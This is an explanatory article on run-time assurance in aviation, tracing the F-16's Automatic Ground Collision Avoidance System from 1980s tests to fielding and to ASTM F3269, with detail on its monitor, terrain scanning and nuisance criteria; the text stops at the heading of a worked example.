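# Run-time assurance in aviation, from the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance to ASTM F3269

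## Controlled flight into terrain and the idea of run-time assurance

Run-time assurance (RTA) keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and switching to a trusted fallback when needed. In aviation, it lets a pilot or uncertified software fly an aircraft while a simpler system stands by to take over before the aircraft breaks a limit. The best-known example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground and then hands it back. The US Air Force began fitting it in September 2014 and credits it with saving pilots' lives. In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, an industry standard that applies the same method to drones and, potentially, to other aircraft.

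Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft crashes into the ground while still under control. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper by the system's developers, defines it in more detail as a collision with terrain, water, trees or a man-made obstacle before the planned touchdown. The definition includes crashes in which disorientation had reduced the pilot's ability to fly, so "controlled" describes the aircraft's state more than the pilot's.

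Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL also attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses to such crashes and about 24 per cent to mid-air collisions, the second most common cause. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* lists 34 F-16 crashes into terrain and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or between two and three crashes a year.

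### Why pilots fly working aircraft into the ground

According to the Air Force flight surgeon Rocky Jedick, spatial disorientation and loss of consciousness from g-forces are two of the most common human factors in combat aviation deaths. In a hard turn, a fighter presses its pilot into the seat with up to nine times the force of gravity. The heart then struggles to pump blood up to the brain, and the pilot may pass out. The pilot regains consciousness after the g-forces ease, but a diving fighter can hit the ground before that happens.

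Spatial disorientation is a mistaken sense of which way is up. In cloud, at night or over featureless water, a pilot can feel level while the aircraft banks and descends. Air Force Magazine describes two deaths in late 2014, when the Air Force had just started installing Auto GCAS. On 6 November, Matthew LaCourse, a retired lieutenant colonel flying as a contract pilot, became disoriented during an intercept mission and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. On 1 December, Captain William Dubois became disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East.

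AFRL's list of causes also includes target fixation, distraction and task saturation. A pilot diving to attack something on the ground can concentrate so hard on the target that they don't notice the ground. Task saturation means having more to do than the pilot can keep up with. A cockpit warning may rescue a distracted pilot, but it can't help one who is unconscious.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the method, opens with an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows how little time there can be to prevent a crash. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) adds that the nose was 55 degrees below the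 horizon and the speed above 600 knots. An automatic voice called out the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two, recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The four parts

Auto GCAS is one case of a general arrangement with four main parts. The complex function performs the main task, but nobody has enough evidence to show that it will always behave safely. It may be software, hardware or a human pilot. The recovery function is a fallback that can be much simpler because it only needs to keep the aircraft safe. The safety monitor detects misbehaviour and decides which function is in control, and the RTA switch passes on only that function's commands. Hobbs and colleagues call the complex function the "primary controller" and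 the recovery function the "backup controller", and other writers use other terms.

In ground collision avoidance, the complex function is the pilot. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of F3269, states in a footnote that a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree, but that human performance includes failure modes the pedigree does not fully address. The safety monitor is software that continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery function is an autopilot manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g. When the predicted path is about to meet the ground, the switch gives the autopilot's commands priority over the pilot's. Control returns to the pilot once the aircraft is flying clear of the terrain.

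The calculation uses the aircraft's motion and the shape of the ground, but not the reason the pilot has failed to pull up, so the same software covers an unconscious student and a pilot fixated on a target. Hobbs and colleagues treat this independence from the pilot's condition as an important property of run-time assurance in general. If the safety mechanism does not depend on the inner workings of whatever is flying the aircraft, engineers can replace the pilot with a neural network and keep the same kind of protection.

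The hard part is deciding when the monitor should act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that waited until the limit was reached would always be too late, so it has to act while the recovery function can still succeed. But acting much earlier would interfere with fighter pilots, who often have good reason to fly fast and close to the ground.

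This division of labour lets engineers prove safety by showing that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work, without showing that the complex function flies the mission well. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof then gets no harder as the complex function grows more elaborate, and engineers need not repeat it each time that function changes.

### Design-time assurance

Conventional certification relies on design-time assurance, which means showing before a component is used that it will behave as required, based on evidence from its development and testing. According to ASTM, this approach assumes that each piece of software and hardware contributes independently to the safe operation of the aircraft, which is why each piece needs its own evidence.

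Flight testing alone cannot supply that evidence for the most dangerous failures. The benchmark in commercial aviation is "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Regulators therefore look closely at how developers specified, built and checked a component, as well as how it performs.

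Most of this work in civil aviation follows three documents. The broadest is ARP4754A, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, from the engineering society SAE International. It covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole. Developers determine what each function must do and how serious its failure would be, then assign requirements to individual items of software and hardware. DO-178C covers the software and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware. Both come from RTCA, a US aviation standards body.

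The safety assessment also gives each function a design assurance level, a letter that sets how rigorous its development must be. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that such a failure can involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failures. Level E is for failures with no effect on safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it.

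RTCA issued DO-178C in December 2011, the latest in a series that began in 1982. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one means of compliance, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The guidance consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. A team writes requirements, refines them into a design and then into code, and keeps records that link each requirement to its code and back. It tests the software against the requirements, then measures structural coverage, which Mobility Engineering describes as evidence of which parts of the code the tests have exercised. If some code has never run, the team may have to add tests. DO-254 applies a comparable discipline to the design of electronic hardware.

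In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it rests on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Software that meets its requirements exactly can still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong.

### Where the evidence is hard to get

For a bought-in autopilot, the obstacle is often paperwork. The manufacturer may have no DO-178C records or may not release the source code. ASTM gives the example of a car component that has a long service history in another safety-critical industry, but nobody can show that it complies with aviation's development practices. The component may be excellent, but much of the missing evidence concerns how it was developed, and a later buyer cannot easily recreate that evidence.

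A neural network poses a deeper difficulty, because its developers may be unable to link requirements to code even if they kept every record. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint AI committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts trained models with conventional software. People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and they can trace its source code to functional requirements. Training produces a design that people cannot directly understand or trace in that way. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability is lost in the training process and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because no requirements document specifies either.

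The same paper also objects that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of systems that choose their outputs by sampling, as chatbots usually do. The objection is weaker for a flight-control network with fixed weights, which normally gives the same output each time, so engineers can repeat a test. But they still cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement. Structural coverage does not help much either, because a typical network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. A few tests can run all of its code while revealing little about how it handles untested inputs.

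Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite work that fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C, including a system that classifies runway signs, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. As of August 2025, the first issue of the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE was also limited to level C and below, and it covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming in August 2026. A month later, the European regulator, EASA, was moving towards AI requirements specific to each domain, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

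The exceptions are systems whose correct output is already known for every input. Christensen and colleagues compressed the decision tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems into small neural networks. They compared each network with the whole table and stored the cases it got wrong, at most 3 per cent in the best designs, in a separate lookup table. Together, the network and lookup table give the correct output at every point of the original table. An autopilot that must handle gusts, worn actuators and unfamiliar terrain has no such table to check against.

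Run-time assurance offers a way round this by moving the burden of proof from the complex function to the parts that bound it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If a learned autopilot does a level A job, its monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A by design-time methods, but the autopilot need not. This saves effort only if those trusted parts are much simpler than the autopilot. ASTM advises designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise want some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

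The civil standard grew out of flight experience and theory. NASA engineers had worked on automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters since the mid-1980s and later adapted it to small drones. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, this work caught the FAA's interest and led to the ASTM working group behind the 2017 edition. Control theorists had been studying the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a high-performance one, since 1998. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the ideas in F3269 to that research. The first worked example in the 2021 edition is a ground collision avoidance system with a pilot as the complex function, and the second is a machine-learning autopilot.

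## From cockpit warnings to automatic recovery, 1970s to 2014

The first systems meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain warned the crew. US airliners began carrying ground proximity warning systems in the mid-1970s. These sounded an alarm when the aircraft's height and rate of descent suggested that it was about to hit the ground. The earliest versions measured only the ground directly below, so they could be late to detect a steep slope ahead, and some crews had as little as five seconds between the alarm and impact. Enhanced systems, introduced in the 1990s, compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn up to a minute ahead, but the crew still has to fly the escape maneuver.

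The US Air Force put six warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite them. The warnings may still have saved some pilots. In *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues (1998) attributed ground collisions to an increase in low-altitude flights and heavier pilot workload, which may have offset some of the warnings' benefit.

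False alarms were a large part of the trouble. A fighter pilot flying low is often only seconds from the ground, so a warning that leaves time to hear it, understand it and pull up will sound many times when the pilot already has the situation under control. A later warning annoys pilots less but gives them less time to react. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the systems off. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes the same habit among operators of light aircraft.

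Even a well-timed warning can't help a pilot who has passed out from g-forces. Such a pilot is incapacitated for about 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). The student's dive over Arizona was far shorter than that.

Conscious pilots miss warnings too. On 22 June 2009, Captain George Bryan Houghton was practising steep strafing attacks at night in an F-16. He concentrated so hard on the laser spot marking his target that he lost track of his altitude. FlightGlobal reported that he did not respond to three cockpit alert systems or to a ground controller's urgent calls to pull up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) adds that a pilot who does respond may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre.

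### The first automatic recoveries

Engineers began testing automatic recovery in 1984 on the AFTI/F-16, one of the first F-16s built. The Advanced Fighter Technology Integration programme had rebuilt it for research at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its digital flight controls made automatic recovery practical. The pilot's stick sent commands to a computer, which moved the control surfaces, so software could replace the pilot's commands with its own.

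In one phase of the programme, the Automated Maneuvering Attack System, the computer also flew attack manoeuvres. General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986) collects conference papers on that phase, including interim flight test results.

More ground-avoidance tests followed from 1991 to 1993. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the AFTI/F-16, according to Skoog's *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009). Skoog, who managed the later tests for NASA, counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and more than 40 evaluation pilots over 22 years of work on the aircraft. These totals appear to include work on avoiding mid-air collisions.

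In *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account of the programme, Shapiro writes that Auto GCAS was fully functional by the early 1990s and that work then stopped because of data on crashes that involved spatial disorientation. "Fully functional" is generous, because Fergione and colleagues describe the system on the research aircraft as less sophisticated than its successor, and tests of the successor exposed a dangerous weakness.

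### The joint US and Swedish tests, 1997 to 1998

Sweden also had reason to want automatic recovery. Its air force routinely flew at 100 feet over mountains. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week reporter's account of a flight with the test team (on F-16.net), puts the Swedish air force's rate of controlled flight into terrain at about twice that of the US Air Force.

AFRL, NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's Flight Test Center worked with Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency on an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*, 1998). They were considering it for the F-16 and Saab's JAS 39 Gripen. At the start of flight testing, FlightGlobal reported that the system could eliminate 95 per cent of military ground-collision crashes.

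The team used a two-seat F-16D with updated electronics, which was much closer to a squadron aircraft than the original AFTI/F-16. Lopez describes three additions: a data transfer unit that ran the terrain software; a cartridge that held the terrain map, navigation software and a model of how the aircraft responds; and software in the flight control computer that carried out the recovery.

By the autumn of 1998, the team had made 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. Some re-enacted fatal accidents. For safety, the pilots set a high minimum altitude, so that the software started the recovery as if the ground were hundreds or thousands of feet higher. In one run, with the minimum set at 6,000 feet, a test pilot imitated someone passing out in a hard turn and let the nose fall. Auto GCAS took over at 530 knots with the nose 55 degrees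 below the horizon, and the aircraft bottomed out 280 feet above the minimum.

Such runs were hard to fly accurately. The first attempt at that run ended early because the aircraft exceeded the speed limit for the test. Engineers in a mobile control room stopped a re-enactment of a bombing accident when the dive steepened to 28 degrees, 8 degrees more than planned. When the pilots dived at the side of a mountain, none would set the minimum below 100 feet.

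The team also had to find out whether Auto GCAS would interfere with ordinary missions. With the minimum set at 50 feet, the test pilot flew a low-level course at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots, passing through gaps in the hills and rolling inverted to pull down behind ridges. Auto GCAS never took over. The test involved only one expert pilot on a planned route, but earlier systems had sounded constant false alarms during this kind of flying.

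Pilots insisted on final authority, so the team at first let them override the autopilot at any time during a recovery. This was dangerous. Skoog told Aviation Week that a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, or switch Auto GCAS off with a paddle on the stick. In run-time assurance terms, the first design let commands from two sources through at once, and the revised design still did so in pitch.

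According to the same account, the system was now about 95 per cent ready. It needed faster processors and possibly a second source of navigation data, although the processor trouble appeared only near 800 knots. It had no funding for production.

### The nuisance criterion

A nuisance activation is a takeover that the pilot regards as unwarranted, in a situation the pilot would have handled safely. To avoid these, engineers needed to know when a competent pilot would have acted. Earlier efforts had measured this by height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a thousand feet is ample in level flight but too little in a steep, fast dive.

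The team measured time instead. Let *t*₀ be the last moment at which the planned recovery would still clear the terrain if the aircraft continued on its current path. The available time at any earlier moment *t* is *t*₀ − *t*, which reaches zero well before impact. An F-16 in a 45-degree dive at 500 knots loses about 1,550 feet while it pulls out at five g. If it kept diving, it would cover that height in 2.6 seconds. The last chance to recover therefore comes at least 2.6 seconds before impact, and earlier if the aircraft first has to roll upright.

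Test pilots set the threshold in flights between January and October 1997. They flew towards the ground at various angles and, when they were as close as they were willing to go, triggered a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up automatically. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* presents this as the technique for developing nuisance criteria. Because the autopilot flew every pull-up the same way, the results depended on when the pilots acted, not on how hard they pulled.

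The pilots repeated each approach at lower and lower altitudes for as long as they felt comfortable. After each run they rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had triggered the recovery earlier or later than they intended. They considered a recovery premature if more than 1.5 seconds of available time remained, so an automatic takeover that early would count as a nuisance.

Air Force Magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time from impact, but that cannot be right for a steep dive, because recovery is already impossible by then. Burns told the magazine that the team designed Auto GCAS to activate between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available time. An alert pilot should therefore have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds before the trigger threshold. At the lower limit of 0.25 seconds, an F-16 flying at 500 knots travels about 210 feet, and errors in position, terrain data and the predicted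 pull-up must all fit within that distance.

Lyons and colleagues call the 1.5 seconds the "nuisance budget". They explain that a recovery has to be "aggressive" and "timely" for pilots to accept it. A gentle pull-up needs more room, so it has to begin earlier, when the pilot still sees no danger. Only a recovery that uses much of the aircraft's performance can wait until the pilot sees the danger.

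They also argue that the timing criterion is the same for all aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects what each type can do. The 1997 flights could not establish this, because the pilots were flying a fighter, and crews of tankers or transports might want much more time. The pilots were also test pilots who knew in advance that they were flying towards a mountain.

The broader finding, that pilots will reject a system that interferes, has better support. Pilots had switched off warnings for decades, and the 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed at Edwards said they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms.

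### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers ranked three requirements in order of priority. Skoog lists them, and Shapiro gives more detail:

1. Do no harm. Auto GCAS must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. The pilot must be free to fly at low level, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation.
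3. Prevent collisions. Auto GCAS must automatically manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes third because a fighter spends almost all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, and a faulty takeover at any of those times could cause a crash. Skoog's version of the first requirement permits a manoeuvre only with "reasonable certainty" that it will not make matters worse. If the navigation data become too poor, for example, the F-16's system goes into standby. The pilot then has no automatic protection, but is no worse off than in an aircraft without Auto GCAS.

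The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. If the designers had put preventing collisions first and started every recovery two seconds earlier, the system could have tolerated larger errors in the map or the predicted path, and in theory it would have prevented more crashes. But it would also have taken over from pilots who were about to pull up anyway, and many would probably have disabled it. The evidence that pilots would do this comes mainly from warning systems, but a takeover during an attack is far more intrusive than an alarm.

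The ranking means accepting that Auto GCAS will not prevent every crash. Lyons and colleagues give the design target as preventing up to 98 per cent of historical incidents, a figure based on past accidents and not a measured success rate.

### The flight tests before fielding

The Pentagon's push to reduce accidents revived the project. In May 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered a 50 per cent cut in accident rates across the armed forces. A separate goal, in place by 2005, was to cut controlled flight into terrain by 75 per cent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* records that the Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council set up nine task forces to reduce accidents. A working group under the aviation task force recommended Auto GCAS as the way to reach the 75 per cent goal.

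In 2007, AFRL, NASA and Lockheed Martin began the Fighter Risk Reduction Project to turn the research software into a product. The test aircraft was a Block 50 F-16D, a version in squadron service. Skoog's test plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, inverted flight and different loads under the wings. The team also planned to measure how much error the navigation system, terrain data and autopilot introduced, and to check that pilots could physically tolerate the recoveries.

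The team simulated every run before flying it. Over smooth terrain, the first runs left at least four seconds of available time. Later runs of the re-enacted accidents reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. These limits protected the crews, but Auto GCAS in service takes over later than the plan allowed those runs to go, with less than a second left. Evidence about the last second therefore came partly from simulation, and one purpose of the flights was to check that the simulation was accurate.

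Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and more than 141 flight hours. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is a strong result for a flight test programme, but it cannot show that failures are very rare. Even if the runs were a fair sample of real emergencies, no failures in 1,670 recoveries would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in 560.

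The last flight crossed parts of Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It included re-enacted accidents and low-level flying. In Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, Canney, a Lockheed engineer, recalled seeing the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor with no nuisance activations. The 416th Flight Test Squadron at Edwards then took over the test aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the squadron's testing was still under way in November 2012, and the squadron finished testing with the production software in March 2013.

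### The case for fielding

Much of the case for Auto GCAS rested on a review that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began in 2003. Shapiro reports that the study Mapes received had counted accidents but lacked the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. Mapes checked the accident reports and obtained the hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He presented the case at a Joint Safety Summit in Florida less than a year later.

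Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would preserve $65 worth of aircraft, while Skoog gives a return of 23 to one. The ratio depends heavily on which aircraft and costs an analyst includes. The working group's 2006 business case estimated that Auto GCAS would save 11 pilots and 17 F-16s worth $615 million. Dividing that sum by the Fighter Risk Reduction Project's cost of about $26 million gives a ratio close to Skoog's, but leaves out the cost of fitting the system to the fleet.

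Skoog forecast that automatic ground collision avoidance would save 62 lives, 81 aircraft and $3.7 billion across the Air Force's F-16s, F-22s and F-35s. Including the Navy raised the forecast to 247 lives, 283 aircraft and $12.7 billion. Such forecasts project past crash rates over the aircraft's remaining years, so they depend on the assumption that nothing else would reduce the rate. That assumption was reasonable at the time, because the rate of ground collisions among US fighters had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite better training and more warnings.

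Pilots objected mainly to giving up control. FlightGlobal reported in 2009 that they worried especially about the computer taking over during steep strafing attacks, in which a pilot deliberately dives at the ground. Mark Wilkins, a retired colonel who advised the Defense Safety Oversight Council, answered that the algorithms were designed not to interfere and that pilots could set the minimum height for each mission. He also said that Auto GCAS would have saved Houghton, who died in such an attack after failing to respond to several warnings. Nobody can prove that, but automatic recovery was meant for cases in which a pilot doesn't respond to warnings.

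By 2009, Skoog had counted five deaths and seven accidents since the project began that Auto GCAS could have prevented. The Air Force had by then approved money to install it on F-16s from Block 40 onwards, with fielding expected after 2012. Installation began in September 2014, 30 years after the first tests on the AFTI/F-16. Older F-16s had to wait for new processor cards because their analogue flight control computers had no software to modify.

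## How the F-16 system predicts a crash and recovers

Throughout a flight, Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the recovery path and compares it with the terrain map. It does this 12 times a second, according to *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015). In nearly every cycle, the path is clear and the pilot stays in control.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) divides the software into four components. A trajectory predictor simulates the recovery, a terrain scanner reduces the map to a profile of the ground ahead, and a collision estimator compares that profile with the predicted path. These three components form the safety monitor. The fourth, the flight control coupler, is the recovery function and flies the manoeuvre.

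### Finding the aircraft on the map

Each cycle starts with navigation data. An inertial navigation system tracks the aircraft by adding up its accelerations and rotations. It responds immediately, but its errors grow over time, so the F-16 uses GPS to correct them.

The software looks up the aircraft's position in a terrain map, which the pilot loads before take-off, as Burns told Air Force Magazine. The first research version, in the 1980s, had no map. It used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a hill ahead. Engineers switched to a digital map in 1992. A forward-looking radar could also detect a hill ahead, but its transmissions can reveal a fighter's position, so the F-16 system relies mainly on sensors that transmit nothing.

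The map is a grid of points, called posts, each with a latitude, longitude and elevation. On the F-16 the posts are about 90 metres apart and come from a radar survey by the Space Shuttle Endeavour in February 2000. Older military maps combined surveys from different decades. Their elevations could be wrong by hundreds of feet, especially at the boundaries between map sections, and Suplisson reports that this made them unsuitable for Auto GCAS. Such errors could trigger a recovery over flat ground, or prevent a needed one if a hill was missing from the map. The shuttle collected its data in ten days with one method, so the results were much more consistent, although the US mapping agency had to fill gaps in the first release.

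The shuttle's radar measured the height of whatever first reflected its signal, which was often a treetop or a roof. This helps with collision avoidance, because aircraft must avoid trees and buildings as well as the ground. In thinner woodland, though, the signal may have passed through part of the canopy. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, gives the vertical accuracy as 9 metres, with the largest errors over steep ground. The survey stopped at 60 degrees north, which excludes most of Alaska, so flights there need terrain data from another source.

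The aircraft's height and the height of the ground must also be measured from the same surface. GPS measures height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while the shuttle map uses height above mean sea level. The two surfaces can be tens of metres apart, so the navigation software has to convert between them.

### Scanning the ground ahead

Checking the recovery path against every post for several miles around would be slow, so the scanner first selects an area. In straight flight, this is a fan that starts just in front of the aircraft and widens with distance. When the aircraft turns, the fan shifts toward the inside of the turn. An aircraft in a steep dive could pull out in any direction, so the scanner uses an octagon. The exact shape depends on airspeed, turn rate and flight path angle.

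The scanner then divides the area into strips, or bins, that lie across the direction of flight, and keeps only the highest post in each bin. Arranged by distance, these heights form a two-dimensional profile, like the outline of a range of hills seen from the side.

Keeping only the highest post is cautious, but it removes all left-right information from the profile, so the system treats a canyon wall well to one side as if it stood directly in the aircraft's path. According to Suplisson, this kept pilots in early flight tests from flying as low in canyons as they wanted. The designers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the scan to the smallest shape the software allows. This reduces nuisance activations, but it also reduces protection, because the narrower scan may miss high ground that the aircraft is about to turn towards.

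### Simulating the recovery

The trajectory predictor simulates the roll and 5 g pull from the aircraft's current flight condition. If the bank angle is 90 degrees or less, the roll and the pull begin together. If it is more than 90 degrees, the autopilot rolls first and begins to pull as the bank passes through 90 degrees, because pulling while partly upside down would steepen the dive.

The prediction is useful only if the simulated aircraft flies like the real one. The 1998 research version, described in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tracked the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and its own processing delays. It simulated the roll with movement in three directions and rotation about three axes, then switched to a simpler model of the nose pitching up. It also calculated how much speed the aircraft could trade for height. At low speed the wings cannot produce 5 g,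 so the production software predicts a gentler pull, down to a minimum of 2 g.

### The trigger, the pull-up and the return of control

The collision estimator lays the predicted path of a simulated recovery over the terrain profile and adds a safety buffer. If any part of the path touches the profile, the estimator sends a recovery request. The developers call this recovery a "fly-up". According to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, it begins when the path and profile touch. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering Auto GCAS, as long as an immediate pull-up would still clear it.

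The pilot may get a brief warning before the recovery. Two chevrons move together on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and meet to form an X as the recovery begins. Air Force Magazine describes the chevrons as part of Auto GCAS, but Suplisson attributes the F-16's advance warnings to a separate system based on a 4 g pull-up by the pilot. On the Swedish Gripen, Saab built the warning into Auto GCAS, which alerts the pilot about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it takes over.

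Once the recovery begins, the coupler commands pitch, roll and yaw, and it can cancel the pilot's inputs. Its commands go to the inner control loop, the part of the flight controls that keeps the F-16 stable and moves its control surfaces in normal flight. The 1998 version rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees a second and increased the pull-up by about 4 g a second. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky at minus 1 g. During one such recovery, a spare data cartridge broke out of its case, hit the canopy and flew towards the back seat, where a reporter was sitting.

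The pull continues until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In the design by Griffin and colleagues, the collision estimator sends the coupler a "termination angle" with each request, presumably the climb angle at which the recovery can end. The 1998 version disengaged when the flight path pointed above the threatening terrain, and a recorded voice said, "You got it!" The pilot can end the recovery earlier.

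The system keeps predicting the aircraft's path after control returns to the pilot. On the reporter's flight, a second peak behind the first triggered another brief fly-up about a second later. A pilot who is still unconscious when the nose drops again is therefore still protected. But each recovery can slow the aircraft. In one run at a mountainside, its speed fell from 465 knots to about 400.

### Integrity checks and standby

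Auto GCAS goes inactive if a recovery might do harm, because its developers made doing no harm their first priority. An unnecessary takeover could, for example, steer the aircraft into another one flying in close formation.

Because the coupler can move the control surfaces, Griffin and colleagues required it to meet the certification standards for flight-critical functions. It must run on redundant hardware so that a single fault does not corrupt its commands. Other components, such as the scanner, can run on ordinary avionics computers without redundancy, where a fault could produce a false recovery request.

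To guard against this, the team put software called System Wide Integrity Monitors inside the flight control system to check the health of the other components and determine whether a recovery would be safe. In run-time assurance, this is part of the input manager's function. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the protection as a combination of hardware and software checks on manoeuvre requests. This combination lets engineers use cheaper, less reliable computers for much of the calculation while keeping the final decision on the redundant hardware.

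A map error is harder to catch than a failed computer because wrong data can still arrive on time and in the right format. The 1998 version could catch some of these errors by comparing the ground contours measured by its radar altimeter with those on the stored map. A mismatch could mean that the measurements, the map or the aircraft's estimated position was wrong. When the aircraft flew upside down, the altimeter could not detect the ground, and the software relied on inertial data for altitude.

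Auto GCAS goes into standby when the navigation data are poor or when the pilot lowers the landing gear, since a pilot who is landing flies toward the ground on purpose. The 1998 version also went into standby when the pilot opened the air refuelling door or selected alternate flaps. The system does not protect the aircraft while in standby.

Several F-16 operators asked for protection during landing too. A study indicated that automatic recoveries with the gear down would be difficult to integrate and could cause many nuisance activations. In most past gear-down accidents, the aircraft did not stay on the glide path, the correct line of descent to the runway. Griffin and colleagues therefore proposed helping the pilot fly the landing, with options ranging from cues on the head-up display to a fully automatic touchdown.

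The team also had to fit the coupler into older F-16s, about 1,400 of which had analogue flight control computers in 2012. Changing the circuits that kept the aircraft stable would have required extensive testing to prove them safe again. But each of the computer's four redundant branches had an empty card slot, so the team put a digital processor in each one. The processors add the coupler's commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before the original circuits receive them. The coupler can therefore counteract the pilot's input without changes to the original cards.

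### A worked example

A simplified calculation, which is not the flight code, illustrates how much height a recovery needs. It assumes flat ground and constant speed.

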